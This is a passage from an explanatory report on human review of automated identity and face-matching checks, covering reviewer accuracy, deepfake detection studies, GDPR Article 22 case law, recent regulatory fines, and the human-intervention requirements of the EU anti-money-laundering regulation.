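Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces slowly and feature by feature, outperform novices. "Super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces, do too. *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* (2025) compared 32 of them with 32 people of ordinary ability and found them better at both matching and remembering faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, found that super-recognisers in the Berlin police also did better on difficult searches with real forensic images.

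Selecting skilled reviewers therefore looks more promising than training them. In the Sydney tests, some officers scored 100% and a significant proportion scored below 70%. White and colleagues suggest that experience didn't help partly because officers rarely find out whether they were right. A bank's reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right to refuse a customer.

Even good reviewers tire and become less accurate over a long session. *Face matching in a long task* (2015) reports that neither enforced rest nor switching desks prevented this decline.

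### Can reviewers spot a deepfake?

A reviewer may also have to decide whether the face in a selfie or video is real. How well people do this depends heavily on the tool that made the fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people real photographs and generated faces. Before training, accuracy on single images ranged from about 57% for StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, to about 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024. Accuracy for GPT-5 images was 75% to 82%. The newer images often looked too polished, and untrained people noticed this more easily than small flaws in skin or earrings.

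Training worked better here than for face matching, but only when it suited the image generator. Lessons on the typical flaws in GPT-5's images raised accuracy on those images from 82% to 94%, while a general course lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion images from 88% to 81%. Participants showed no significant decline five months later. However, a reviewer can't know which tool a fraudster used, and the tools change.

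Recent studies conflict on how well people detect deepfake videos. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were equally confident about both. *Is this real?* (2026) found that people beat an algorithm at detecting deepfake videos but had trouble with still images. In *DF26* (2026), which used a newer collection of fakes, people caught only 52.6% of the fake videos, barely better than chance. The clips were silent and five seconds long, so a reviewer with a longer recording might do better. Skill at detecting fake faces may not extend to voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues found that people could detect both above chance, but that being good at one did not make someone good at the other.

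People in *DF26* also labelled 24% of the real videos as fake. If reviewers made errors at the same rates on 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom were using deepfakes, they would catch about 11 of the fakes and wrongly accuse about 235 genuine people. They would probably accuse fewer in practice, because half of the videos in the experiment were fake and people who rarely see fakes are likely to suspect fewer videos. Still, a reviewer's impression that a video looks wrong is weak grounds for rejecting someone.

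### Judging two photographs and settling a case

Participants in the face-matching experiments judged fixed images and couldn't request a better selfie, call the applicant or look at another document. Many wrongly rejected people need a reviewer who can do these things, and some were rejected for reasons unrelated to the face comparison.

| Why the software refused | What a second look at the same images can achieve | What could settle the case |
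|---|---|---|
| The selfie was too dark | The reviewer may recognise the applicant or repeat the error | A new selfie in better light |
| The applicant changed her surname | Nothing, because the face was never in doubt | A marriage certificate |
| An outside record holds her old address | Nothing | A recent official letter |
| She can't blink for the liveness check | The reviewer can confirm the face but not complete the check | A video call or a different test |

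Uber accused the driver Valorie Maloney of fraud after she took her married name. To settle her case, someone had to ask about the name, or at least consider an innocent explanation when reading the documents, and skill at matching faces would not have helped with either.

California's unemployment appeals board overturned most of the disqualifications it considered. This is some evidence that a review of the whole case can reverse many refusals, although the original problem was often unopened mail rather than faulty software. The laboratory studies test a much narrower task, so they don't show how accurate such decisions are.

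A firm that says it has human review could mean either job. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each pair of photos may catch some bad matches, but can do little for a user whose documents conflict. The distinction also matters legally, because European rules depend on whether a person had a real influence on the outcome.

### The case for removing reviewers, and for keeping them

The best argument for removing people from face matching is that they are inconsistent. When reviewers vary as much as the Sydney officers did, an applicant's result depends partly on who opens her file. People also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have less experience with, as *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) notes. Reviewers drawn mostly from one racial group could therefore add their own bias to the software's.

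Software gives the same answer to the same images every time, so a reviewer who makes different mistakes is valuable to someone the software always gets wrong. Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that a first human reviewer adds more than a second. Average ratings of same-person pairs by two separate groups of people had a correlation of 0.89, compared with about 0.5 between people and the algorithm. A panel of three reviewers, such as Uber used, may therefore give less protection than it appears to, because a photo that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the others.

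Reviewers also create security and privacy risks. An employee who can approve rejected applicants could take bribes from fraudsters, and one who can open customers' files could copy their passports. These risks grow as more people have access and more freedom to overrule the software. They are good reasons to restrict and log access, but the experiments here don't measure how often such abuse happens, so they can't show that it outweighs the benefit of review.

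Delay is a weaker objection to human review when reviewers check only rejections. Reviewing every applicant would hold up people the software could have accepted in seconds. Checking only rejections avoids this, and most rejected applicants would presumably prefer an answer tomorrow to a refusal today. Delay becomes a serious problem when an existing customer can't reach her money while she waits.

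The main reason to keep human reviewers is that they can do things the software can't. They can notice scars, marks or tattoos, which an algorithm may ignore, as Edakoth and colleagues point out. They can ask why a name has changed. With enough authority, they can also make exceptions, which is the job NIST gives its trusted referees. They don't need to check every selfie to do this. The evidence favours leaving routine face comparisons to good software and using people where they can obtain new information, even though that leaves fewer, more expensive reviewers.

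### Ben Green's objection to relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 40 policies that required people to oversee government software and found that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that relying on this oversight can make matters worse. It legitimises flawed software, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software or asking whether to use it at all. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

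Green extends this to rules that require more than a rubber stamp. In an opinion article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author warn against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure. Working conditions are part of the problem. Green says in *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

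In the Manjang case, for example, Uber's defence cited "robust" human review. This made the process sound safer than it had been for the courier, whose complaint went to a team without access to his face checks.

Green's first claim is arguably too sweeping for identity checks. The untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues caught about 80% of even the most convincing false matches, and the researchers conclude that human review reduces the software's errors. Green could object that the volunteers had good photographs and no time limit, and didn't see the software's answer. The automation-bias experiments support this objection, since people who saw a wrong answer became less accurate, but lower accuracy doesn't mean that reviewers can't help.

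Another reply is that removing the reviewer doesn't fix the software. An applicant with facial paralysis who fails a blink test is no better off when the firm stops claiming that someone will look at her case. This is a good reply to anyone who uses Green's work to justify closing a review desk, but it doesn't refute Green, who argues against using oversight as an excuse to adopt bad software. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then test whether people can oversee it effectively before putting it into use with human oversight.

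That test would be practical for a bank. It could give its reviewers a set of past rejections that it now knows to be right or wrong, with normal time limits and the software's answers on screen, and count how many genuine people and how many fraudsters they accept. A bank that hasn't done this has little basis for telling customers that its reviewers protect them, or for telling its managers that the reviewers are useless.

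## Does data protection law give a rejected person the right to a human decision?

If software alone refuses someone a bank account in the European Union, that person can usually insist that a human reconsider. The right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It doesn't cover trivial refusals or those in which a human reviewer already had a real say, and the bank may still refuse after reconsidering. The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in February 2026. In Brazil, a rejected person can demand a review, but software may carry it out.

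Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if no applicant objects.

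The prohibition applies if there is a decision, software alone made it, and its effect is serious enough. The firm must then qualify for one of three exceptions, and it must meet an extra condition if the decision uses biometric data.

### Is "could not verify" a decision?

A bank could argue that software which reports "could not verify" has made no decision and has only recorded that evidence was missing. That is reasonable after one failed attempt, for example if the app asks an applicant for a photo without glare and she can continue a minute later. It is much less convincing once she has run out of attempts and the bank has closed her application or left it "pending" for weeks.

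In SCHUFA, the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated credit score. The UK regulator has proposed a similar definition, "a conclusion or outcome", according to *Automated decision-making*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. An applicant who is left without an account has received an outcome, whatever status code the software used. SCHUFA concerned a loan, so extending it to a failed selfie check is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

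The bank might also argue that comparing faces isn't "profiling". The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A face match only checks whether two pictures show the same person, so it probably isn't profiling. A fraud score based on a new SIM card and a virtual post-office box would probably count as profiling, because it estimates how far the bank can trust the applicant.

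This probably doesn't take the face match outside Article 22, which covers automated processing "including profiling" and so isn't limited to profiling. Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, gives some support for a narrower reading because it describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of people. The CJEU's list of conditions doesn't require such an evaluation, but the Court did not have to settle the point because SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling.

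### When has software decided alone?

A refusal is solely automated unless an employee examines it before it takes effect and can change it. A review that happens only after the applicant complains does not count. Many firms have people review some cases and let software refuse others. Under GBG's default settings, an applicant with a face score of 72 goes to a reviewer and one with a score of 65 fails automatically, so Article 22 protects only the applicant who scored 65. A bank that automates its acceptances and has people decide every refusal would make no solely automated refusals.

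The employee's involvement has to be real. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025 says that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case warrants it, according to the trade news site PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). British lawyers describe the UK test similarly. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a reviewer who has discretion to alter the decision with one who rubber-stamps it. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

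These tests are more about whether a reviewer has the authority to overrule the software than whether the reviewer is accurate. If a reviewer honestly examines a dark selfie but repeats the software's mistake, that may well count as meaningful human involvement. The applicant then loses the Article 22 right to have a human reconsider the decision, which she would have had if software alone had refused her. So a firm could comply by employing reviewers who are free to disagree with the software but rarely notice its mistakes.

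A regulator that suspected rubber-stamping could ask how often reviewers change the result. In the earlier worked example, reviewers approved 8,110 of the 11,600 people whom the software had rejected, or about 70%. If they had approved only 1% of those cases, the bank would have trouble showing that they were exercising judgement. A low rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, though, because a bank with much better software would have fewer mistakes to correct.

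### How serious must the effect be?

Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person. Refusing someone a bank account seems at least as serious. The applicant may be able to try another bank, but people refused credit can usually try another lender too.

The effect may not have to involve much money. In a 2025 judgment, the CJEU considered an automated refusal to give an Austrian woman a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It treated the refusal as falling under Article 22, although nobody had asked it whether the effect was serious enough.

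The case is stronger for a basic bank account. EU law gives people who live legally in the EU a right to one, so refusing it affects a legal right. At the other extreme, a photo-sharing app might award a badge to users who pass a selfie check. Going without the badge is probably not significant, unless the user earns a living through the app and customers expect to see it.

### The exceptions, and what comes with them

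A firm may let software make a serious decision alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The scope of the contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, that received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month and automatically cancelled contracts with people whose credit scores were too poor. One applicant received a rejection one minute after a welcome message. The supplier estimated that manual checks would take half an hour each and require about 18 full-time employees. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority accepted that this made automation necessary.

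On the Austrian authority's reasoning, a bank may need to automate its acceptances but will often struggle to show that it needs to automate its final refusals, because employees would only have to check the rejected applications by hand. Reviewing the 11,600 rejections in the worked example at 12 minutes each would take 2,320 hours, which one or two employees could manage if the 100,000 applications arrived over a year. Other authorities are free to disagree, and campaigners expected both companies in the Austrian case to appeal.

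Banks might next rely on the exception for legal authorisation, since recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. However, a legal duty to identify customers does not obviously permit banks to let software refuse them, and the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, has its own rule on automated refusals. In SCHUFA, the CJEU also required any national law that authorises automated decisions to give people at least human intervention, a chance to state their case and a right to challenge the result. The law must also oblige firms to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, which would be hard without measuring how many genuine people they reject.

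Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given. If a selfie is the only way to open the account, the applicant has little choice but to agree. A bank that relies on consent therefore needs to offer a genuine alternative, such as a branch visit, though a visit probably doesn't count if the nearest branch is three hours away.

When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22 itself requires at least three safeguards. Suppose a bank's automated system rejects a woman who changed her surname after getting her passport. She can obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", which is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the bank. She can express her point of view, for example by sending her marriage certificate. She can also contest the decision, and the bank then has to consider whether to change it. A support agent with no power to reopen the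 application would not meet the Dutch draft's standard.

The right is of little use to people who don't know about it. Nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land's report on a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026.

### The extra condition for face data

Article 22 is stricter about decisions based on the GDPR's special categories of data, which include biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that "allow or confirm" unique identification, and a selfie check is meant to confirm an identity. This weakens the argument a bank might make that a one-to-one comparison falls outside the category because it only checks an identity the applicant has already claimed.

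If the condition applies, it is no longer enough that the decision is necessary for a contract. The bank needs suitable safeguards and either the applicant's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Where no such law exists, the bank has to rely on consent, and therefore has to offer an alternative to the selfie.

This gives some wrongly rejected people more protection than others. An applicant refused because an outside record held her old address was not refused on biometric data, so the ordinary exceptions are enough to allow an automated refusal. It is unclear how much protection an applicant has if she fails a liveness check because she can't blink. That check doesn't establish who she is, so a bank could argue that the refusal did not rest on biometric data in the legal sense, even though the same recording would have been used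 for the face comparison if she had passed.

The table applies each element to a user whose selfie the software has finally failed to match, with no human review.

| Element | Ordinary bank account | Basic bank account | Badge on a photo-sharing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, once attempts run out | Yes, once attempts run out | Probably |
| Did software decide alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
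| Is the effect serious enough? | Probably | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| Which exception could apply? | Consent, if there is a real alternative, or a specific law | The same, but consent is more doubtful if she has nowhere else to go | None needed |
| Does Article 22's biometric condition apply? | Yes | Yes | No, but the GDPR's general limits on using face data do |
| Is there an Article 22 right to a human? | Very probably | Yes | Probably not |

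### Is a vendor's score itself the decision?

Banks often buy the identity check from a vendor, and each can say that the other made the decision. The credit agency SCHUFA made this argument in a case involving a woman known as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients decided whom to lend to.

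The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score. The bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to because it had not formally made the decision.

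If an identity vendor sends a bank a face score or the word "declined", and the bank refuses everyone who fails, the vendor's output determines the decision, as SCHUFA's score did. The output describes a match rather than predicting future behaviour, but the applicant is in the same position. The Austrian authority applied SCHUFA to KSV1870, the credit agency that had supplied the energy company and had called its scores "merely recommendations". According to PPC Land, the authority ordered KSV1870 to stop calculating scores for automated decisions unless the person had explicitly consented.

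The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker where the vendor only follows the bank's instructions. SCHUFA collects its own data and designs its own scores, whereas many identity vendors let the bank choose the tests and set the threshold. The GDPR would then usually treat the vendor as a processor, a firm that handles data for somebody else. The bank makes the decision, which is still solely automated if the bank always follows the score. But if the vendor searches its own database of suspected fraudsters, collected from many clients, and decides whom to flag, it looks much more like SCHUFA and may owe the applicant an explanation itself.

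Token human involvement at the bank may not protect such a vendor either. The Court asked how strongly the lender relied on the score, not whether an employee took the final step. It set no numerical threshold, so a vendor whose clients overrule it in one case in ten can't be sure whether the ruling covers it.

People have won small sums over such scores. A regional court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

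### What the firm has to explain

Software at Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company, had assessed the woman who was refused the €10 phone contract. The judgment, available on the free case-law database BAILII, calls her CK. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had refused her based on an automated assessment that it was not.

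An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

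A useful explanation of a failed identity check would tell the applicant which step she failed and which data it used. For example, the bank could say that the software found her new selfie too different from the portrait on her licence, but that the licence itself passed. "You did not meet our requirements" would clearly fall short, and "Your face score was 65 and our threshold is 70" isn't much better, since she can't tell what to do about it. The bank could add that a more recent document might produce a different result. It may not know whether it would, because face-matching software doesn't give reasons for a low score, but it should at least know which test she failed.

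Banks also worry that explanations teach fraudsters how to pass, and vendors want to protect their methods. The Court did not dismiss these interests, but a firm that cites a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. Crossmint's practice of rejecting people on a risk assessment without giving reasons would be hard to defend if the rejection were a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

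This right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. If a person with real authority refused the application, the applicant can still ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected, but she can't use this provision to demand the logic behind the decision. Firms therefore have another reason to claim that a human was involved, so applicants have reason to ask what that person did.

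### The Hamburg and Uber fines

Regulators have fined firms for failing to explain automated refusals and for making automated decisions at all. Neither of the two main recent cases involved an identity check.

In September 2025, the Hamburg data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not give adequate reasons and, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, sent boilerplate. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted it. In an earlier German case, a bank was fined €300,000, also over an unexplained credit card refusal (NCPDP, *German Federal Data Protection Authority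 imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*).

The Hamburg commissioner gave the poor explanations as the ground for the case, not the automated refusals themselves. The announcement also says that such decisions are lawful only under narrow conditions, so writing better letters does not in itself allow a bank to keep refusing people automatically.

The Dutch authority went further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, confirmed the amount and the grounds in its October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and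 had not told drivers enough about them. It also said that Uber has since stopped.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, gives the reasoning. It refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" and says the effect was significant because a blocked driver can't work or earn through the app. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

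*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) reports that Uber disputes important parts of this. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because Uber deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, and PPC Land calculates that it was about 46% of the legal maximum.

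Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The appeal could well change the outcome, because an analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was being challenged.

The fraud flags concerned things like unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, so the decision doesn't show how the authority would treat a failed selfie. Its reasoning would seem to apply, though, if software checked the face and suspended the worker without anyone looking. The authority's view of temporary suspensions may matter more to banks. It considered a temporary loss of income serious enough, although firms often describe a freeze as a holding measure that comes before any decision. A bank whose software froze an account that receives someone's wages would face the same objection, even if a person reviewed the freeze a week later.

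### Has the EU changed Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, it would also state that a firm may decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision.

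That sentence is aimed at the argument that automated refusal isn't necessary because the bank could easily have had an employee review the application. An applicant can make that argument under the current text, but under the proposed text the bank could answer that the availability of an employee is irrelevant.

The change had not become law when PPC Land described it in August 2026. It also appears not to have become law by 16 October, when *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still gave Article 22 as the rule that restricts such decisions in the EU.

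### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to the lawyer Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

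The new rules still cover only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but much more now depends on whether the rejected person asks for human intervention. A British bank that automatically refuses an applicant because her address doesn't match no longer has to show that the automated decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her consent. It does have to tell her about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks.

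Face matching remains under stricter rules because Parliament kept the limits on special category data. A significant decision based on such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. British applicants rejected because of a face match therefore still have protection close to the EU's, but those rejected because of their address have less protection than before.

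The details remain unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The Commission also plans a statutory code of practice.

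The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This still matters under the new rules, even though a British bank can now automate most refusals openly and so has less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. A bank that does pretend still avoids having to tell the applicant about the automated decision or offer her human intervention afterwards.

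### Brazil's right to a review, but not by a human

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) lets people request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their consumer or credit profile. The law passed in 2018 required a human to carry out the review, but a presidential measure removed that requirement in December of that year. Congress tried to restore a human-review requirement in 2019, but the president vetoed it.

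A Brazilian bank can therefore answer a request for review by running the case through software again. If it uses the same software and photos, the applicant will get the same refusal. Different software might recognise her, or she might pass with a new selfie if the bank allows one. Neither would help someone whose marriage certificate explains the mismatch, unless the bank has programmed its software to accept the certificate.

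Kenya's data regulator, by contrast, decided in 2026 that a challenge must go to a human with the authority to reverse the outcome, according to PPC Land.

Brazilian applicants have a right to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, subject to commercial secrecy. If the firm withholds this information on grounds of secrecy, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An audit could expose software that keeps rejecting people with darker skin or facial differences, but it would not by itself get the person who complained an account.

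## What do customer-identification and AI rules require before a customer is refused?

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will require "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses software to accept or refuse customers. Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes lets a bank leave such decisions to software alone, for example with the applicant's consent, but Article 76(5) has no such exceptions. India's central bank already expects a bank officer to consider an application before rejecting it, a rule that followed a court case about a blink test. The EU's AI Act does not regulate most identity checks.

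### The conditions in Article 76(5)

The article allows decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems if a firm meets these conditions:

1. The system processes only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks on who customers are and why they want the service.
2. A decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the firm checks someone is subject to meaningful human intervention. The purpose is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.
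3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspected money laundering.

The compliance consultant Nonnemann notes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the regulation supplements the GDPR and covers insurers, crypto firms, lawyers and estate agents as well as banks. The regulation would not help a courier locked out of a delivery app, because the app's checks on couriers are not anti-money-laundering checks.

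The limit on data could affect how banks use fraud signals. A passport and an address clearly belong to customer due diligence, but the age of an email account or a recent change of SIM card less clearly does. A bank whose software refuses people partly on such signals would have to argue that it collected them for the required checks.

The regulation lets firms form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers, but it does so under a different chapter, so on a plain reading software is not allowed to use that information to refuse anyone. Under Article 75, a bank must also assess a partner's information before refusing an applicant because of it, and must record where the information came from. These rules would give some protection to an honest applicant whom another bank has wrongly marked as a fraudster, at least when the marker arrives through such a partnership.

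Article 76 also affects face checks, because it lets firms process the GDPR's special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to prevent money laundering. Firms must tell applicants about this processing, keep the data accurate and secure, and avoid decisions based on it that would lead to "biased and discriminatory outcomes". A bank could rely on this article instead of consent to justify its selfie check. But it would have trouble showing that face matching is strictly necessary if it also accepts customers who visit a branch.

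The condition on discrimination concerns outcomes, so a bank could breach it without meaning to if it bought a product like Dingo, which rejected darker-skinned participants more often in the General Services Administration study. Unlike NIST's 25% rule, the condition sets no numerical limit, so supervisors will have to decide how large a gap between groups to allow.

Article 76(5) also closes a gap in the GDPR that lets a bank avoid explaining a refusal by involving a person. The bank will have to give the customer both human intervention and an explanation.

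### Does the rule end instant account opening?

The second condition applies to accepting a customer as well as refusing one. Taken literally, it would stop a bank from opening an account in seconds based only on a software decision.

The wording supports this strict reading. The condition applies to "any decision", which suggests that a person must be involved in each case, not just in supervising the system. When the EU's legislators wanted supervision of a system, they used other words. Article 75 lets partners share AI-generated information only if the processes that produced it had "adequate human oversight". The condition would also add little to the separate right to challenge a decision if a person had to step in only when a customer complained.

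However, "subject to" could describe a decision that an employee can revisit, even if nobody has to review it first. Nonnemann considers it no longer realistic for large financial institutions to review every customer manually. If legislators had meant to abolish instant account opening across the EU, they would presumably have said so openly.

In the earlier worked example, the software accepts 88,400 of the bank's 100,000 applicants, including 200 fraudsters.

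| | Reviewing the 11,600 rejections | Reviewing the 88,400 acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $4 a case | $46,400 | $353,600 |
| Time at 12 minutes a case | 2,320 hours | 17,680 hours |
| Errors available to correct | 9,800 genuine people refused | 200 fraudsters accepted |

Even if reviewers caught all 200 fraudsters, the bank would save only $200,000. Reviewers would also wrongly refuse some genuine applicants whom the software had accepted. At an error rate of 1%, that would be 882 people. Giving reviewers 20 seconds a case would cut the work to about 490 hours, but such a brief intervention would hardly be meaningful.

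A sensible compromise would be for a person to review each refusal before it becomes final, while staff check samples of the acceptances and can close accounts opened by mistake. This would use human review where it can correct the most errors. But the article doesn't distinguish between acceptance and refusal or define "meaningful human intervention", so a bank that adopts the compromise takes a legal risk until a supervisor or court decides whether it complies.

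### When does a failed check become a refusal?

The regulation separately forbids a bank to take on a customer whose identity it can't verify. This gives the bank only a weak argument that the law required the refusal and the rule therefore doesn't apply. A person or system still had to conclude that the bank couldn't verify the applicant, and that conclusion may be wrong.

The right to an explanation probably covers applicants the bank turned away. Article 76(5) refers to refusing to enter into a relationship "with a customer", which only makes sense if "customer" includes applicants.

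| What happens | Is it a decision that needs human intervention? |
|---|---|
| The app asks for another photo because of glare | No, because the application continues |
| The applicant runs out of attempts and the bank closes her application | Yes |
| The application stays "pending" for weeks | Probably, at some point |
| The applicant has no accepted document and closes the app | Probably not, because the bank has decided nothing |
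| An existing customer fails a new check and the bank closes her account | Yes, because the rule covers keeping a customer |
| The bank freezes her account while it investigates | Unclear |

The regulation's record-keeping rule makes indefinite "pending" statuses hard to defend. A bank must keep an applicant's documents for five years. If it never opened an account, that period starts on the date it refused her, so the bank must be able to say when that was.

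Account freezes are a more serious gap. A bank that suspends an account for three weeks hasn't ended the relationship, and the wording on refused transactions covers only "occasional" ones, which take place outside a continuing relationship. A customer whose house deposit is frozen may therefore have to rely on the GDPR or on her contract with the bank.

### Explanations when the bank suspects a crime

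The right to an explanation is weakest for people the software wrongly flags as criminals. A bank that suspects money laundering has to report it to the national financial intelligence unit. Article 73 forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, or that it is assessing, or may assess, her activity. Without this rule, a bank might warn a real launderer in time to move the money.

Suppose software labels an applicant's genuine old licence as a forgery, and the bank refuses her an account and files a report. She can't challenge the report, and probably won't learn that it exists. But the exception in Article 76(5) covers only matters relating to the report, so the bank can still tell her that it could not accept the licence and invite her to send another document.

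Banks may be reluctant to do even that. If a bank fully explained every refusal except the suspicious ones, suspects would be tipped off by the missing explanation. Sending everyone the same vague letter avoids this, but honest applicants don't learn what went wrong. The bank could instead name the failed step in every letter without saying whether it suspected fraud. This would protect the investigation about as well and be far more useful to someone whose photo was too dark.

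### From the 2022 guidelines to the 2026 standards

Until the regulation applies, EU banks follow older national laws and the European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding, which took effect in October 2023. The guidelines don't require an employee to take part in the check. Without one, the bank should test for liveness and use reliable software to match the applicant's face with the document. Its written policy should state which steps are automatic and which need a person. If poor evidence leaves doubt about an applicant, the bank should stop the process and either restart it or send the applicant to a face-to-face check.

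Restarting does nothing for someone who fails the same test every time, and the guidelines leave the choice to the bank.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has drafted more detailed rules, building on a version from the Banking Authority. It published them for consultation in February 2026 as *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). After receiving 325 responses, AMLA completed its final report on 30 September and submitted the standards to the European Commission for adoption. AMLA proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force, so they would have to enter into force by about 10 January 2027 to apply on the same day as the regulation.

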